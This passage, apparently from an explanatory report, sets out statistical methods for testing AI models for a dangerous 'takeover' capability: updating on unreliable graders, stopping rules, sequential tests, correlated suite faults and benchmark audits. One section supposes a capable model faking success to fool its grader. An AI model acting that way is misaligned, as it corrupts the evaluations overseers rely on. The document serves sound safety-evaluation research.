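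Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule to a set of possibilities for which rigidity fails. The developer needs to consider four possibilities, because the grader may be sound or faulty and, in either case, the success may or may not be real. If the developer assigns new probabilities to all four, later news about the grader will change them correctly.

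Huber (2014) makes a similar case in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, using a sock that looks red. Sophia's confidence that the sock is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when she looks at it. She then learns that the lighting makes all socks look red, and Weisberg expects her to return to 0.1. But Huber says that if the only direct change was in her confidence about the colour, she doesn't know that her eyesight caused it. For all she believes, it was "a lapse of rationality", so learning about the lighting gives her no reason to change her mind.

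Huber and Wagner show that Jeffrey's rule can handle a faulty grader, but only if the developer thinks of the fault before the verdict arrives and supplies new probabilities for all four possibilities. The rule doesn't say what those probabilities should be. Huber accepts that the paradox may limit where the rule applies, though not its validity.

Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, offers a way of filling in those numbers. In his example, Sabeen sees what looks like a red cube. She is 90% sure that the lighting is normal and thought beforehand that the cube was as likely to be green as red. If the lighting is normal, she has learned that the cube is red. If it is a trick light that can make anything look any colour, she has learned nothing about the cube. Gallow tells her to update separately under each theory of the lighting and average the answers, weighting each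 theory by its probability:

P′(H) = P(H|T₁, E₁) × P(T₁) + P(H|T₂, E₂) × P(T₂) + …

Here T₁, T₂, … are the background theories, and E₁, E₂, … are what the experience shows if each is true. Sabeen's confidence that the cube is red rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, then returns to 0.5 when she discovers the trick light. If a grader has a 90% chance of being infallible and a 10% chance of being useless, a verdict of "real" raises the probability of H from 20% to 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 33.5%. It drops back to 20% when the developer finds the fault.

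Updating only on the statement "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red" exposes Sabeen to a sure loss. Gallow shows that this update lowers her confidence in normal lighting from 90% to 82%, and that a green-looking cube would have lowered it by the same amount. A bookmaker could therefore sell her a $110 bet on normal lighting for $99, then buy it back for $90 whichever colour she saw.

Gallow's rule can also depend on order if the developer applies it to one verdict at a time. Suppose graders X and Y both return "real" for a transcript that started with a 50% chance of being real. The developer knows that a sound grader is never wrong and that at least one of the two is sound, and considers it equally likely that only X, only Y or both are sound. In either order, the developer ends up certain of E, but gives whichever grader reported first a 78% chance of being sound and the other 67%.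 Gallow's remedy is to return to the original probabilities and apply all the evidence together, which leaves both graders at 67%.

Gallow's basic rule never changes the probability of a background theory. To let Sabeen learn about the lighting, he adds a term that shifts probability towards theories that better predicted the evidence they agree on. With this term, the developer would trust a grader less if it returned "real" suspiciously often. But the developer must also keep its original probabilities, every past verdict and a list of what each verdict would show under each theory of the grader. Gallow takes no position on how to draw up that list. Huber points out that even the extended rule is a special case of Jeffrey's, applied to a finer set of possibilities.

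### Treating the verdict as the evidence

A developer can avoid most of this by updating on the grader's verdict. It can be sure that the grader returned "real" even if it is unsure whether the success was real. The calculation needs only the probability of that verdict if the success was real and the probability if it was not.

Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, compare this approach, which Judea Pearl called virtual evidence, with Jeffrey's rule. Their example is a ball that takes 0.5 ± 0.05 seconds to fall. They recommend Jeffrey's rule if the figures describe where the true time probably lies, and virtual evidence if the clock definitely read 0.5 and the ±0.05 describes its error.

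A reviewer's "90%" can be just as ambiguous. Suppose the developer expects only one apparent success in five to be real, so that the probability of H starts at 11%. If the reviewer means that this success is 90% likely to be real, all things considered, the probability of H rises to 32%. If the reviewer means that the transcript looks nine times as likely with a real success as with a fake one, the probability that the success is real (E) rises to 69%, and that of H to 26%.

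Virtual evidence always fits the developer's existing model, as Munk and colleagues note, but Jeffrey's rule may not. For example, if the developer expects half of all transcripts to show real successes, a reviewer's probabilities should average 0.5 over many transcripts. If they average 0.9, either the reviewer or the developer is wrong. Gyenis (2014) argues in *Bayes rules all* that Jeffrey's rule is a kind of ordinary Bayesian updating, if a person can also update on propositions beyond those whose probabilities they are tracking.

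The developer can then treat the grader's reliability as another unknown in the calculation. Suppose a sound grader returns "real" for 90% of real successes and 15% of other attempts, which gives the factor of 6. The developer also assumes a 10% chance that the grader is faulty and returns "real" for everything.

| What the developer has learned | Grader faulty | E | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 50% | 20% |
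| Verdict is "real" | 17% | 79% | 29% |
| Verdict is "real", grader is faulty | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Verdict is "real", grader is sound | 0% | 86% | 31% |

The last two rows are the same if the developer learns about the grader before the verdict. Background beliefs affect what the verdict supports, as Weisberg wanted, and order makes no difference. The verdict also makes a fault more probable, without any special rule, because a faulty grader was more likely to return it.

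Gallow thinks that moves like this just "move the bump in the carpet". Someone could always discover a reason to doubt the verdict too, such as a corrupted log. He is right in principle, but a developer can add a corrupted log to its list of unknowns, and for most purposes the remaining doubt will be tiny. Faults that nobody thought of are a bigger problem. When one turns up, the developer has to go back to its probabilities from before the verdict and start again with the fault included.

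The developer also has to measure the grader's error rates, using transcripts that people have classified by hand as real successes or fakes. As with a test's detection rate, a small sample gives only a rough estimate. Suppose the rates of 90% and 15% come from 20 known successes and 20 known fakes. If a grader known to be sound then returns a verdict of "real", the 95% intervals for those rates allow the probability of H to be anywhere from 24% to 34%. A developer that starts by treating all error rates as equally likely would use a factor of 4.75 for a single verdict, which gives 30%. If one grader marks a whole suite, the same uncertainty affects every result.

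These calculations assume that the verdict depends on H only through E, which may be false if a more capable model is also better at faking success. Suppose a sound grader returns "real" for 60% of the fakes from models with the capability, and still for 15% of the fakes from models without it. After a verdict of "real", the probability that the success was real is now 84% instead of 86%, while the probability of H is 32% instead of 31%. To measure this effect, the developer would need some of its known fakes to come from models that are good at faking success.

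## Choosing the next test and deciding when to stop

A developer that releases a version as soon as the probability of H drops below 10% can reach opposite decisions about the same model, depending on which test runs first. In the earlier example, version 1 tests negative on A and positive on B. If A runs first, the developer releases the model without running B. If B runs first, the developer sees both results, ends with a 30% probability of H and holds the model back. Order-independence still holds, because it applies only to developers who have seen the same results.

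The table shows what happens to 1,000 versions, 200 of which have the capability, if the two tests are conditionally independent.

| Policy | Versions released | Released with the capability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, release if negative | 680 | 40 | 5.9% |
| Run B, release if negative | 780 | 60 | 7.7% |
| Run both, release if both are negative | 588 | 12 | 2.0% |

The developer's probabilities are still correct when it stops early. Of the 680 versions it releases after a negative on A, 40 have the capability, which matches the 5.9% it calculated. But running B as well would have caught 28 of those 40.

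### When another test is worth running

A test can improve a decision only if at least one of its possible results would change that decision. After a positive on A, no result from B would lead to release, because even a negative would leave the probability at 25%. After a negative on A, B has a 13.5% chance of coming out positive and stopping the release. The developer should therefore run the suite first and red-team only the versions that pass. It would release the same 588 versions as it would by running both tests on every version, with 320 fewer red-team exercises.

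Whether to run B depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous version than to hold back a safe one. A 10% threshold makes sense if it is nine times as bad. Among the 680 versions that pass A, B would stop 28 dangerous releases and hold back 64 safe versions. If holding back a safe version counts as a loss of one unit, the net gain is 28 × 9 − 64 = 188 units, or about 0.28 per version. The developer should run B if testing each version costs less than that. If a dangerous release were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1%, and two negatives would not be enough for release.

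### Why the stopping rule usually cancels

Suppose a developer reports three successes in ten attempts, with the third success on the last attempt. It may have planned to make ten attempts or to stop at the third success. If the success rate is p, the probability of this outcome is 120p³(1 − p)⁷ under the first plan and 36p³(1 − p)⁷ under the second. The 120 and the 36 count the possible orderings. They cancel when the developer compares any two success rates, so both plans lead to the same posterior.

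*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) proves this for any rule that depends only on the recorded results. Once the results are known, the rule determines whether testing stops. The probability of stopping at that point is 1 whether H is true or false, so the decision to stop has a likelihood ratio of 1. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) gives the intuition that a stopping rule makes some results more likely, but equally so under both hypotheses.

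Stopping because money runs out is also harmless, as long as the shortage is unrelated to the model's abilities. But the argument covers only one unchanged version of the model, so it doesn't apply once the model is retrained after a bad result.

The stopping rule no longer cancels out of the likelihood ratio if the developer leaves out some of its runs. Suppose it runs suite A up to three times, stops at the first negative and reports only that negative. If the runs are conditionally independent, the probability of getting a negative to report is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 if H is true and 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.49, so a regulator who knows the policy should put H at 11%, while one who thinks there was only one run would put it at 5.9%. If the full record was positive, positive, negative, a regulator who saw all three runs should put H at 50%, and the policy of stopping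 at a negative would not change that.

Stopping also counts as evidence if it depends on something that isn't in the record. Suppose A comes back negative, and the developer cancels the red-team exercise after an informal trial session that nobody writes up. If the probability of cancelling is 0.6 when H is true, because the trial went alarmingly well, and 0.2 when H is false, the cancellation has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of H from 6% to 16%.

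### What repeated looks do to error rates

Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how often it would give wrong answers if people used it many times, so the stopping rule matters to them. Suppose a tester wants to know whether three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 60%. If the tester planned to make ten attempts, the probability of three or fewer successes at that rate is 5.5%. If the tester planned to stop at the third success, the probability of needing ten or more attempts is 2.5%. At the usual 5% cut-off, the tester can reject the 60% rate under the second plan but not under the first.

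Frequentists object more strongly to checking results repeatedly and stopping when they look decisive, because each check is another chance to be misled. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the method.

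The Bayesian reply goes back at least to 1963, when Edwards and colleagues wrote that researchers could collect data "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience" (quoted by Hendriksen and colleagues). Bayesians can promise calibration, meaning that among all the cases in which a developer stops at a probability of 6%, the model has the capability in about 6%. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder demonstrated this in 2014 with 40,000 simulated experiments, each of which stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Hypotheses that ended with odds of 3.5 to 1 were true about 3.5 times as often as they were false.

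Calibration depends on the prior. Rouder drew the true values in his simulations from the same prior he used in the analysis, but de Heide and Grünwald (2017) point out in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that most priors used in practice are conventions chosen for convenience. With such priors, calibration can hold on average and still fail for particular true values. Some default priors also depend on the sampling plan, so the stopping rule doesn't cancel.

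Frequentist methods are designed to be rarely wrong, whatever the truth is, and Bayesian methods can offer something close to that. Hendriksen and colleagues show that if a hypothesis is false, the probability that the evidence ever multiplies its odds by 20 or more is at most 5%. The same reasoning limits false reassurance. If H is true, the probability that the evidence ever cuts its odds to a twentieth of their starting value or less is also at most 5%, however often the developer checks the results. When H covers many success rates, this limit applies to the probability averaged over those rates, weighted by the prior, and not to the probability at each rate.

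This limit shows how little protection the 10% threshold gives. Going from 20% to 10% means cutting the odds from 0.25 to 0.11, a factor of 0.44, so the threshold guarantees only that the developer will release no more than 44% of the versions that have the capability. In the table above, it released 20% of them when it relied on A and 30% when it relied on B. To guarantee no more than 5%, it would have to wait until the probability of H fell to about 1.2%. A regulator should ask for both the threshold and the share of dangerous versions released, because a developer can be well calibrated about its releases and still release many of the dangerous versions it tests.

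### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for quality control in factories. The tester tracks the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses as results arrive and stops when it reaches an upper or lower boundary. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the test to AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps.

Suppose the developer wants to know whether version 1 succeeds in 10% of attempts, the lowest rate that makes H true, or in 1%. It accepts a 5% risk of error either way. Each attempt changes the log ratio as follows:

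- a failure adds ln(0.90/0.99) = −0.095
- a success adds ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.303

The boundaries are ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944 and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944. If every attempt fails, the log ratio reaches the lower boundary on the 31st attempt, and the developer concludes in favour of 1%. A single success cancels about 24 failures, so the developer would then need 56 failures in total to reach the lower boundary. If two of the first 19 attempts succeed, the log ratio reaches the upper boundary, and the developer concludes in favour of 10%.

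The real error rates are 5.0% for a version that succeeds 10% of the time and 2.3% for one that succeeds 1% of the time. The second is below 5% because a success usually moves the log ratio well past the upper boundary. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 61 to keep both error rates this low. Wald's test needs about 40 on average if the true success rate is 1% and 24 if it is 10%. By the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, which *AgentAssay* cites, no other test with error rates this low needs fewer attempts on average in either case.

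These guarantees apply only to the two rates that the developer specified. If version 1's true success rate is 5%, the test ends at the lower boundary 39% of the time. A run of 31 straight failures is about 19 times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 10%, but it doesn't show that the rate is as low as 1%. A developer that started by treating all rates as equally likely would still assign a 72% chance to the rate being above 1% after those failures.

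### Concluding that a capability is absent

Excluding a 1% rate takes far more attempts. A version with that rate has a 0.99ⁿ chance of failing n times in a row, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. The table shows that most of the gap between 31 and 299 comes from the claim being tested rather than the method.

| Claim | Straight failures needed |
|---|---|
| 1% fits better than 10%, by Wald's test | 31 |
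| The rate is below 10%, at 95% confidence | 29 |
| The rate is below 1%, at 95% confidence | 299 |
| The same for each of ten capabilities, with a 5% risk of any error | 528 each |

The last three rows assume that the developer fixes the number of attempts in advance. The final row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% risk equally among the ten claims.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set out this kind of reasoning for AI developers in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They argue that developers rarely give rigorous evidence of what a model can't do, though they readily show what it can. They treat absence as a success rate below a safety threshold and calculate how many attempts it takes to establish that. A version of Wald's test gives them the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer attempts on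 average when the capability is absent. The example above saves about 35% of attempts.

They also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, meaning they had too few attempts to support the accompanying policy claims. For example, ten failures in ten attempts exclude only success rates above 26%.

Neither Wald's test nor the count of 299 includes a prior, so a developer still has to combine the result with everything else it knows. Both assume that the attempts are independent and that the task represents the real danger.

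### Deciding where to spend the next attempt

A developer can save effort by repeating only those tasks in a suite that still have uncertain results. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, model each prompt's pass rate with a beta distribution, which they update after every answer. They estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above some threshold, such as 95%. For each attempt, their program runs the prompt expected to most reduce the uncertainty about that number.

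The choice of the next test depends only on earlier recorded results, so its probability cancels from Bayes' theorem, just as a stopping rule's does.

They compared this method with running all the prompts in rotation, on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What a pass means | Prompts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | The first of two models gives the preferred answer | 80 | Over 50% |
| ALFWorld | The model completes a simulated household task | 15 | 43–44% |
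| GAIA | The model answers a question by searching the web | 27 | 43–44% |
| JailbreakBench | The model refuses a harmful request | 100 | Little |

On JailbreakBench, the model refused most requests almost every time. The program kept returning to those prompts to check that their refusal rates were above 95%, which running them in rotation would also have done. A developer that treats all refusal rates as equally likely would need 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a rate is above 95%, but only 13 to be as sure that it is above 80%. With thresholds of 80% or lower, Kher and colleagues saved 54% to 84% on the same benchmark.

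The count of prompts above a threshold also doesn't show the worst case. On JailbreakBench, Kher and colleagues estimate a 90% probability that the model refuses at least one harmful request less than 2% of the time, and an attacker needs only one such request. A developer worried about misuse should use its attempts to find the weakest prompt, but Kher and colleagues leave that version of the method to future work. Their method also treats prompts as independent, so a success on one doesn't raise the estimated chance of success on similar ones.

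*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI program that ends testing once the estimate is precise enough. By default it uses a 97% credible interval, a range with a 97% probability of containing the true rate. In nine trials on ordinary benchmarks, with a target interval width of 5 percentage points, optstop would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned attempts and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

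A narrow interval can be misleading when successes are rare. If a developer starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, the interval becomes narrower than 5 points after 68 straight failures. A version that succeeds 1% of the time has an even chance of failing all 68. Pilditch therefore multiplies the interval's width by 5 when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The developer would then need 348 straight failures, and the 1% version would have only a 3% chance of producing them. This safeguard is probably the most important part of the program for dangerous capabilities. The nine trials didn't test it, because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch validated it separately. Pilditch also warns that stopping decisions may be invalid if the model drifts during testing or the order of the tasks isn't random.

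### Guarantees that survive any number of looks

A method is anytime-valid if its error rate stays below a chosen limit over the whole test, however often the tester checks the results and whenever they stop. *CELEUS* (2026) specifies that the decision to stop may use only information available by that point.

Many of these methods rest on an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis being tested. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. A tester can therefore reject the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20. When the test compares two fixed success rates, the likelihood ratio behaves exactly like this wealth, so the Bayesian and the frequentist can use the same calculation.

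Several groups applied the idea to leaderboards in 2026. Khosravi and Huo start with every possible ranking of the models, including ties, which is 545,835 rankings for eight models. They discard a ranking when the gamblers betting against it have, on average, multiplied their money by 20, and they report only what all the remaining rankings have in common. Testers can check the results after every question and drop a model once its position is clear. But they must fix the list of models in advance and, unlike Kher and colleagues, can't choose questions based on earlier answers.

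In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a leaderboard as a network, with an arrow between two models only when the evidence shows that one is better. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, they settled 41 of the 45 comparisons among ten models after two complete runs, using 67% fewer runs than the best rival method. They warn that the guarantee requires independent runs, which nobody can verify from the scores alone. Two runs with different random seeds may still share a cache. A leaderboard only compares models, so a developer can't tell from a model's rank whether its success rate is above 10%.

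Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, consider failures that nobody has thought to test for. Their tester runs the system on typical tasks and notes each failure that differs from all earlier ones. The method then puts an upper limit on the probability that the next session will produce another new kind of failure. Suppose a gambler bets against the claim that this probability is at least 1%, and gains 1% of their wealth in every session without a new kind of failure. After 302 such sessions in a row, they have 20 times their starting wealth. The full method divides the money among bets of different sizes and starting times, because the probability falls as testers discover more failures. The developer can check the upper limit after every session and release the system once the limit is low enough.

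On real coding sessions, Li and colleagues got tighter limits than a standard estimate gave, even when that estimate allowed for only one look at the results. Their basic method requires sessions drawn at random from the tasks users will bring, though an extension allows for a known difference between test tasks and real ones. An attacker who searches for a dangerous failure may find one that ordinary users would almost never trigger, so a low limit for typical use is a poor guide to the risk from deliberate misuse.

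## Several results from one test suite

Wald's test and most other methods for stopping early assume that a version's attempts are independent given its true success rate. Attempts on the same suite often aren't, because they share tasks, a grader, tools and a time limit, and a mistake in any of these affects every attempt. If a firewall setting blocks the model from reaching the server it has to attack, every attempt will fail. If the tasks cover only attacks on unpatched software, the suite can't detect a model that is good at tricking employees out of their passwords.

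A suite effect is an error or bias that a test suite adds to all of its results. It makes the results agree for a reason unrelated to the model, unlike the dependence that comes from not knowing the model's success rate.

### The effective number of tests

Suppose a developer averages n results to estimate a version's success rate. Each result has variance v, and every pair has correlation ρ even for someone who knows the true rate. The variance of the sum consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, which come to nv + n(n − 1)ρv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

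v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent results has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of tests:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When the results are uncorrelated, m equals n, and when they are perfectly correlated, m is 1 for any n. Between these extremes, m approaches 1/ρ as n grows but never reaches it.

| Correlation ρ | 10 results | 100 results | 1,000 results | Ceiling |
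|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred results are worth about nine independent ones, and nine hundred more add less than one.

The developer can't estimate ρ from one suite's results on one version. The suite effect moves all the results by the same amount, so it changes their average without making them more scattered. The developer needs results from several suites on the same version to detect the suite effect.

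### A suite that may be blind

The formula describes the precision of an average, but the developer needs likelihoods to update the probability of H. A simple model of a flawed suite supplies them. Suppose suite C has a 0.3 probability of being blind, meaning it can never detect the takeover capability. Otherwise, it misses the capability with probability 0.2 on each run. It never gives a false positive, and the prior for H is 0.20 as before.

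If H is true, one run is negative with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and three runs are all negative with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 0.306. If H is false, every run is negative. Three negatives therefore lower the odds on H from 0.25 to 0.076, a probability of 7.1%. A developer who treated the runs as independent would use 0.44³ = 0.085 instead of 0.306 and get a probability of 2.1%.

| Tests, all negative | Probability if H is true | Probability of H |
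|---|---|---|
| One run on C | 0.44 | 9.9% |
| Two runs on C | 0.33 | 7.6% |
| Three runs on C | 0.31 | 7.1% |
| Ten runs on C | 0.30 | 7.0% |
| One run on each of two independently built suites | 0.19 | 4.6% |
| One run on each of three independently built suites | 0.09 | 2.1% |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 versions, each tested on its own suite of this kind, 200 have the capability. Of those 200, 60 face a blind suite and pass every run. Of the other 140, 28 pass the first run, about six pass the first two and about one passes all three. In total, 861 versions pass all three runs. Of these, 61 have the capability, and 60 of those 61 faced a blind suite. More runs of the same suites could detect the capability only in the remaining one.

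Repeating the suite cannot lower the probability of H below a certain floor, because if H is true, the probability of an all-negative record never drops below 0.3, the probability that the suite is blind. The lowest possible odds are the prior odds multiplied by that probability, here 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which is a probability of 7.0%. Repeated negatives could bring H down to 1% only if the developer believed beforehand that the suite had at most a 4% chance of being blind. A developer who assumed the runs were independent would put H at 0.007% after ten negatives, about a thousand times too low.

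One negative from each of two independently built suites is better evidence than any number of negatives from one suite. But the positive control that Kaur recommends may be cheaper for the developer. If C comes out positive on a reference model known to have the capability, C isn't blind, at least to that model. A single negative on version 1 then leaves the probability of H at 4.8%, and three leave it at 0.2%. C might still be blind to version 1, though, because the reference model might have attacked by a route that the grader recognises while version 1 uses one that it doesn't.

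The effective number of tests gives a fair approximation here for a few runs, but not for many. If H is true, the correlation between two runs on C is 0.55, so three runs are equivalent to about 1.4 independent tests. Raising 0.44 to the power 1.4 gives a probability of about 0.31, close to the correct 0.306. As the number of runs grows, the approximation gives a floor of 5.3%, but the correct floor is 7.0%. A developer can use the formula to decide how many runs to pay for, but should update with the full likelihoods.

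### What audits of benchmarks have found

The 0.3 in this example is invented, but recent audits show that faults shared by every run are common, even in carefully built benchmarks. None of the benchmarks below tests a dangerous capability directly, although OpenAI has used coding scores to track capabilities under its safety framework.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from public software projects. A model writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. Three engineers checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the model had no way of knowing. For example, one set of tests required a function called get_annotation, a name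 that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. A model could fail such a problem on every run even if its fixes were correct.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 runs. They are not a random sample, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Repeating a problem 64 times couldn't show that its test was unfair, because the same test graded every run.

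The audit also found that the suite can raise scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some problems, so this material must have been in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled from the software's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not.

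OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these, and a separate team of engineers confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the true share could be higher because only the flagged tasks received the deeper review.

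Both benchmarks take their tasks from the history of software projects, where programmers wrote each test to check one particular change. Suites described as "independently built" may therefore share blind spots. Suppose a second suite is also blind 30% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when C is blind, because its builders used the same method. One negative result from each then leaves H at 5.9%, instead of the 4.6% it would be if their blind spots were independent.

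Some of SWE-Bench Pro's tests were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Faults like this make repeated positives less informative. In the earlier example, test A gives a false alarm with probability 0.2. Suppose half of that comes from a 10% chance that A is lenient enough to pass every model every time. Two positives on A would then raise the probability of H from 20% to 59%, while a developer who assumed independence would put it at 80%.

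Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked all 350 problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems by expert mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026), an AI-assisted review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42% after a human review. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

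These errors seem mostly to have made models look less capable than they were. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports Epoch's remark that scores rose across the board after the corrections while rankings stayed similar. It lists GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score as about 35% before the corrections and 72.5% after. The corrections could explain the whole rise only if right answers had been marked wrong on nearly all of the 12 corrected problems, so differences between the runs probably account for some of it.

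None of these percentages is the probability that a suite is blind. A benchmark with faults in 42% of its problems can still detect strong mathematical ability, because plenty of sound problems remain. But a suite for a dangerous capability may have only a few long tasks, in which case a single fault could make it blind. Faults are also harder to find in a task that no model has completed, because no success has shown that the task is possible.

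### Runs of successes and the Klotz model

A developer may be unable to defend any particular figure for the chance of a suite effect. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a similar problem. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) addresses it with conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as 75% confidence that the failure rate meets a target and 5% confidence that failures cluster. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the software.

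In their work, the feared event is a software failure, such as a reactor's protection system not responding. For a dangerous capability, it is the model succeeding at the dangerous task. The equivalent of "failure-free testing" is therefore a clean record, a series of attempts in which the model never completes the takeover. Such a record can hide a capability if the tasks are too hard or broken, whereas failure-free software testing can hide a fault if the test inputs are too easy.

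Salako and Zhao describe the attempts with the Klotz model. In the developer's terms, x is the overall probability that an attempt succeeds, and λ is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the previous one did. The probability of a success after a failed attempt is then x(1 − λ)/(1 − x), which keeps the overall rate at x. If λ equals x, the attempts are independent. Successes cluster if λ is higher than x, and tend to alternate with failures if it is lower.

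Under this model, the pattern of successes matters as well as the count. Suppose version 1 succeeds in three of ten attempts. Its success rate could be 30% with independent attempts, or 10% with clustered successes (λ = 0.5). If the successes came on attempts 4, 5 and 6, the record is about twice as likely under the clustered explanation as under the independent one. If they came on attempts 2, 5 and 8, it is 137 times as likely under the independent explanation.

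*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds a similar effect for self-driving cars. With each additional fatal accident, the cars must then drive much farther without another to justify the same confidence. They must drive farther still if some of the accidents happened in consecutive miles.

The Klotz model directly links each attempt only to the previous one, so the dependence fades with distance unless λ is 1. With x at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, neighbouring attempts have a correlation of 0.44, and a hundred attempts are equivalent to about 39 independent ones. If a suite effect gave every pair of attempts that correlation, a hundred would be equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The Klotz model suits a red team that finds a trick and uses it for a while, or a test machine that an earlier attempt has damaged. It resembles a blind suite only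 when λ is 1 and the first outcome repeats for ever.

### How a clean record can lower confidence

For that extreme case, Salako and Zhao considered three assessors who were 60%, 63% and 83% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, the target for a safety system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Each assessor also had a 5% suspicion that failures cluster and a 5% suspicion that they alternate. As the system passed more tests, the lowest confidence that each assessor could justify rose at first, almost as fast as if the tests were independent. It then peaked and fell towards zero, even though the system never failed.

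To see why, suppose the developer is 80% confident that version 1 succeeds in at most 1% of attempts and 5% confident that successes cluster, and rules out alternation. H is still the claim that the success rate is at least 10%. Salako and Zhao's worst-case prior then has three parts:

- An 80% chance that the rate is 1% and the attempts are independent.
- A 15% chance that the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent.
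- A 5% chance that the rate is 10% and the attempts are perfectly correlated, so that either all of them succeed or none do.

The table shows the probability of H after a clean record. For comparison, one column drops the suspicion of clustering, and the last column replaces the 1% rate with zero.

| Clean attempts | No suspicion of clustering | 5% suspicion, safe rate 1% | 5% suspicion, safe rate zero |
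|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| 33 | 1.1% | 8.0% | 5.8% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 13.3% | 5.3% |
| 150 | Under 0.1% | 20.3% | 5.3% |
| 300 | Under 0.1% | 53.4% | 5.3% |

The first 30 or so clean attempts lower the probability of H because they make a 10% rate with independent attempts implausible. The main explanations left are that the version is safe with a 1% rate, or that H is true and attempts are perfectly correlated. The safe version has a 99% chance of failing each further attempt, while under perfect correlation a version that has failed once is certain to keep failing, so each further clean attempt raises the odds on H by about 1%. The probability of H returns to its starting value after 150 attempts, and after 300 the developer should think H more likely than not. A safe version would be expected to succeed about three times in 300 attempts,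 so a record with no successes starts to suggest a fault in the test.

An occasional success can therefore be reassuring. If version 1 succeeds once, in the middle of 150 attempts, the attempts can't be perfectly correlated. Even if the developer gives the 5% part the λ that best explains the record, about 0.88, the probability of H is 0.6%, compared with 20% for a record with no successes. The success does prove that the version can sometimes complete the takeover, which would matter more if H had a lower threshold. Salako and Zhao find that a few failures can let an assessor's confidence in the software eventually approach certainty, though this may take a great many successful tests. They also find that if the assessor's suspicion of clustering is at least as strong as their confidence in the software, a few isolated failures leave them with no justified confidence, however long testing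 continues.

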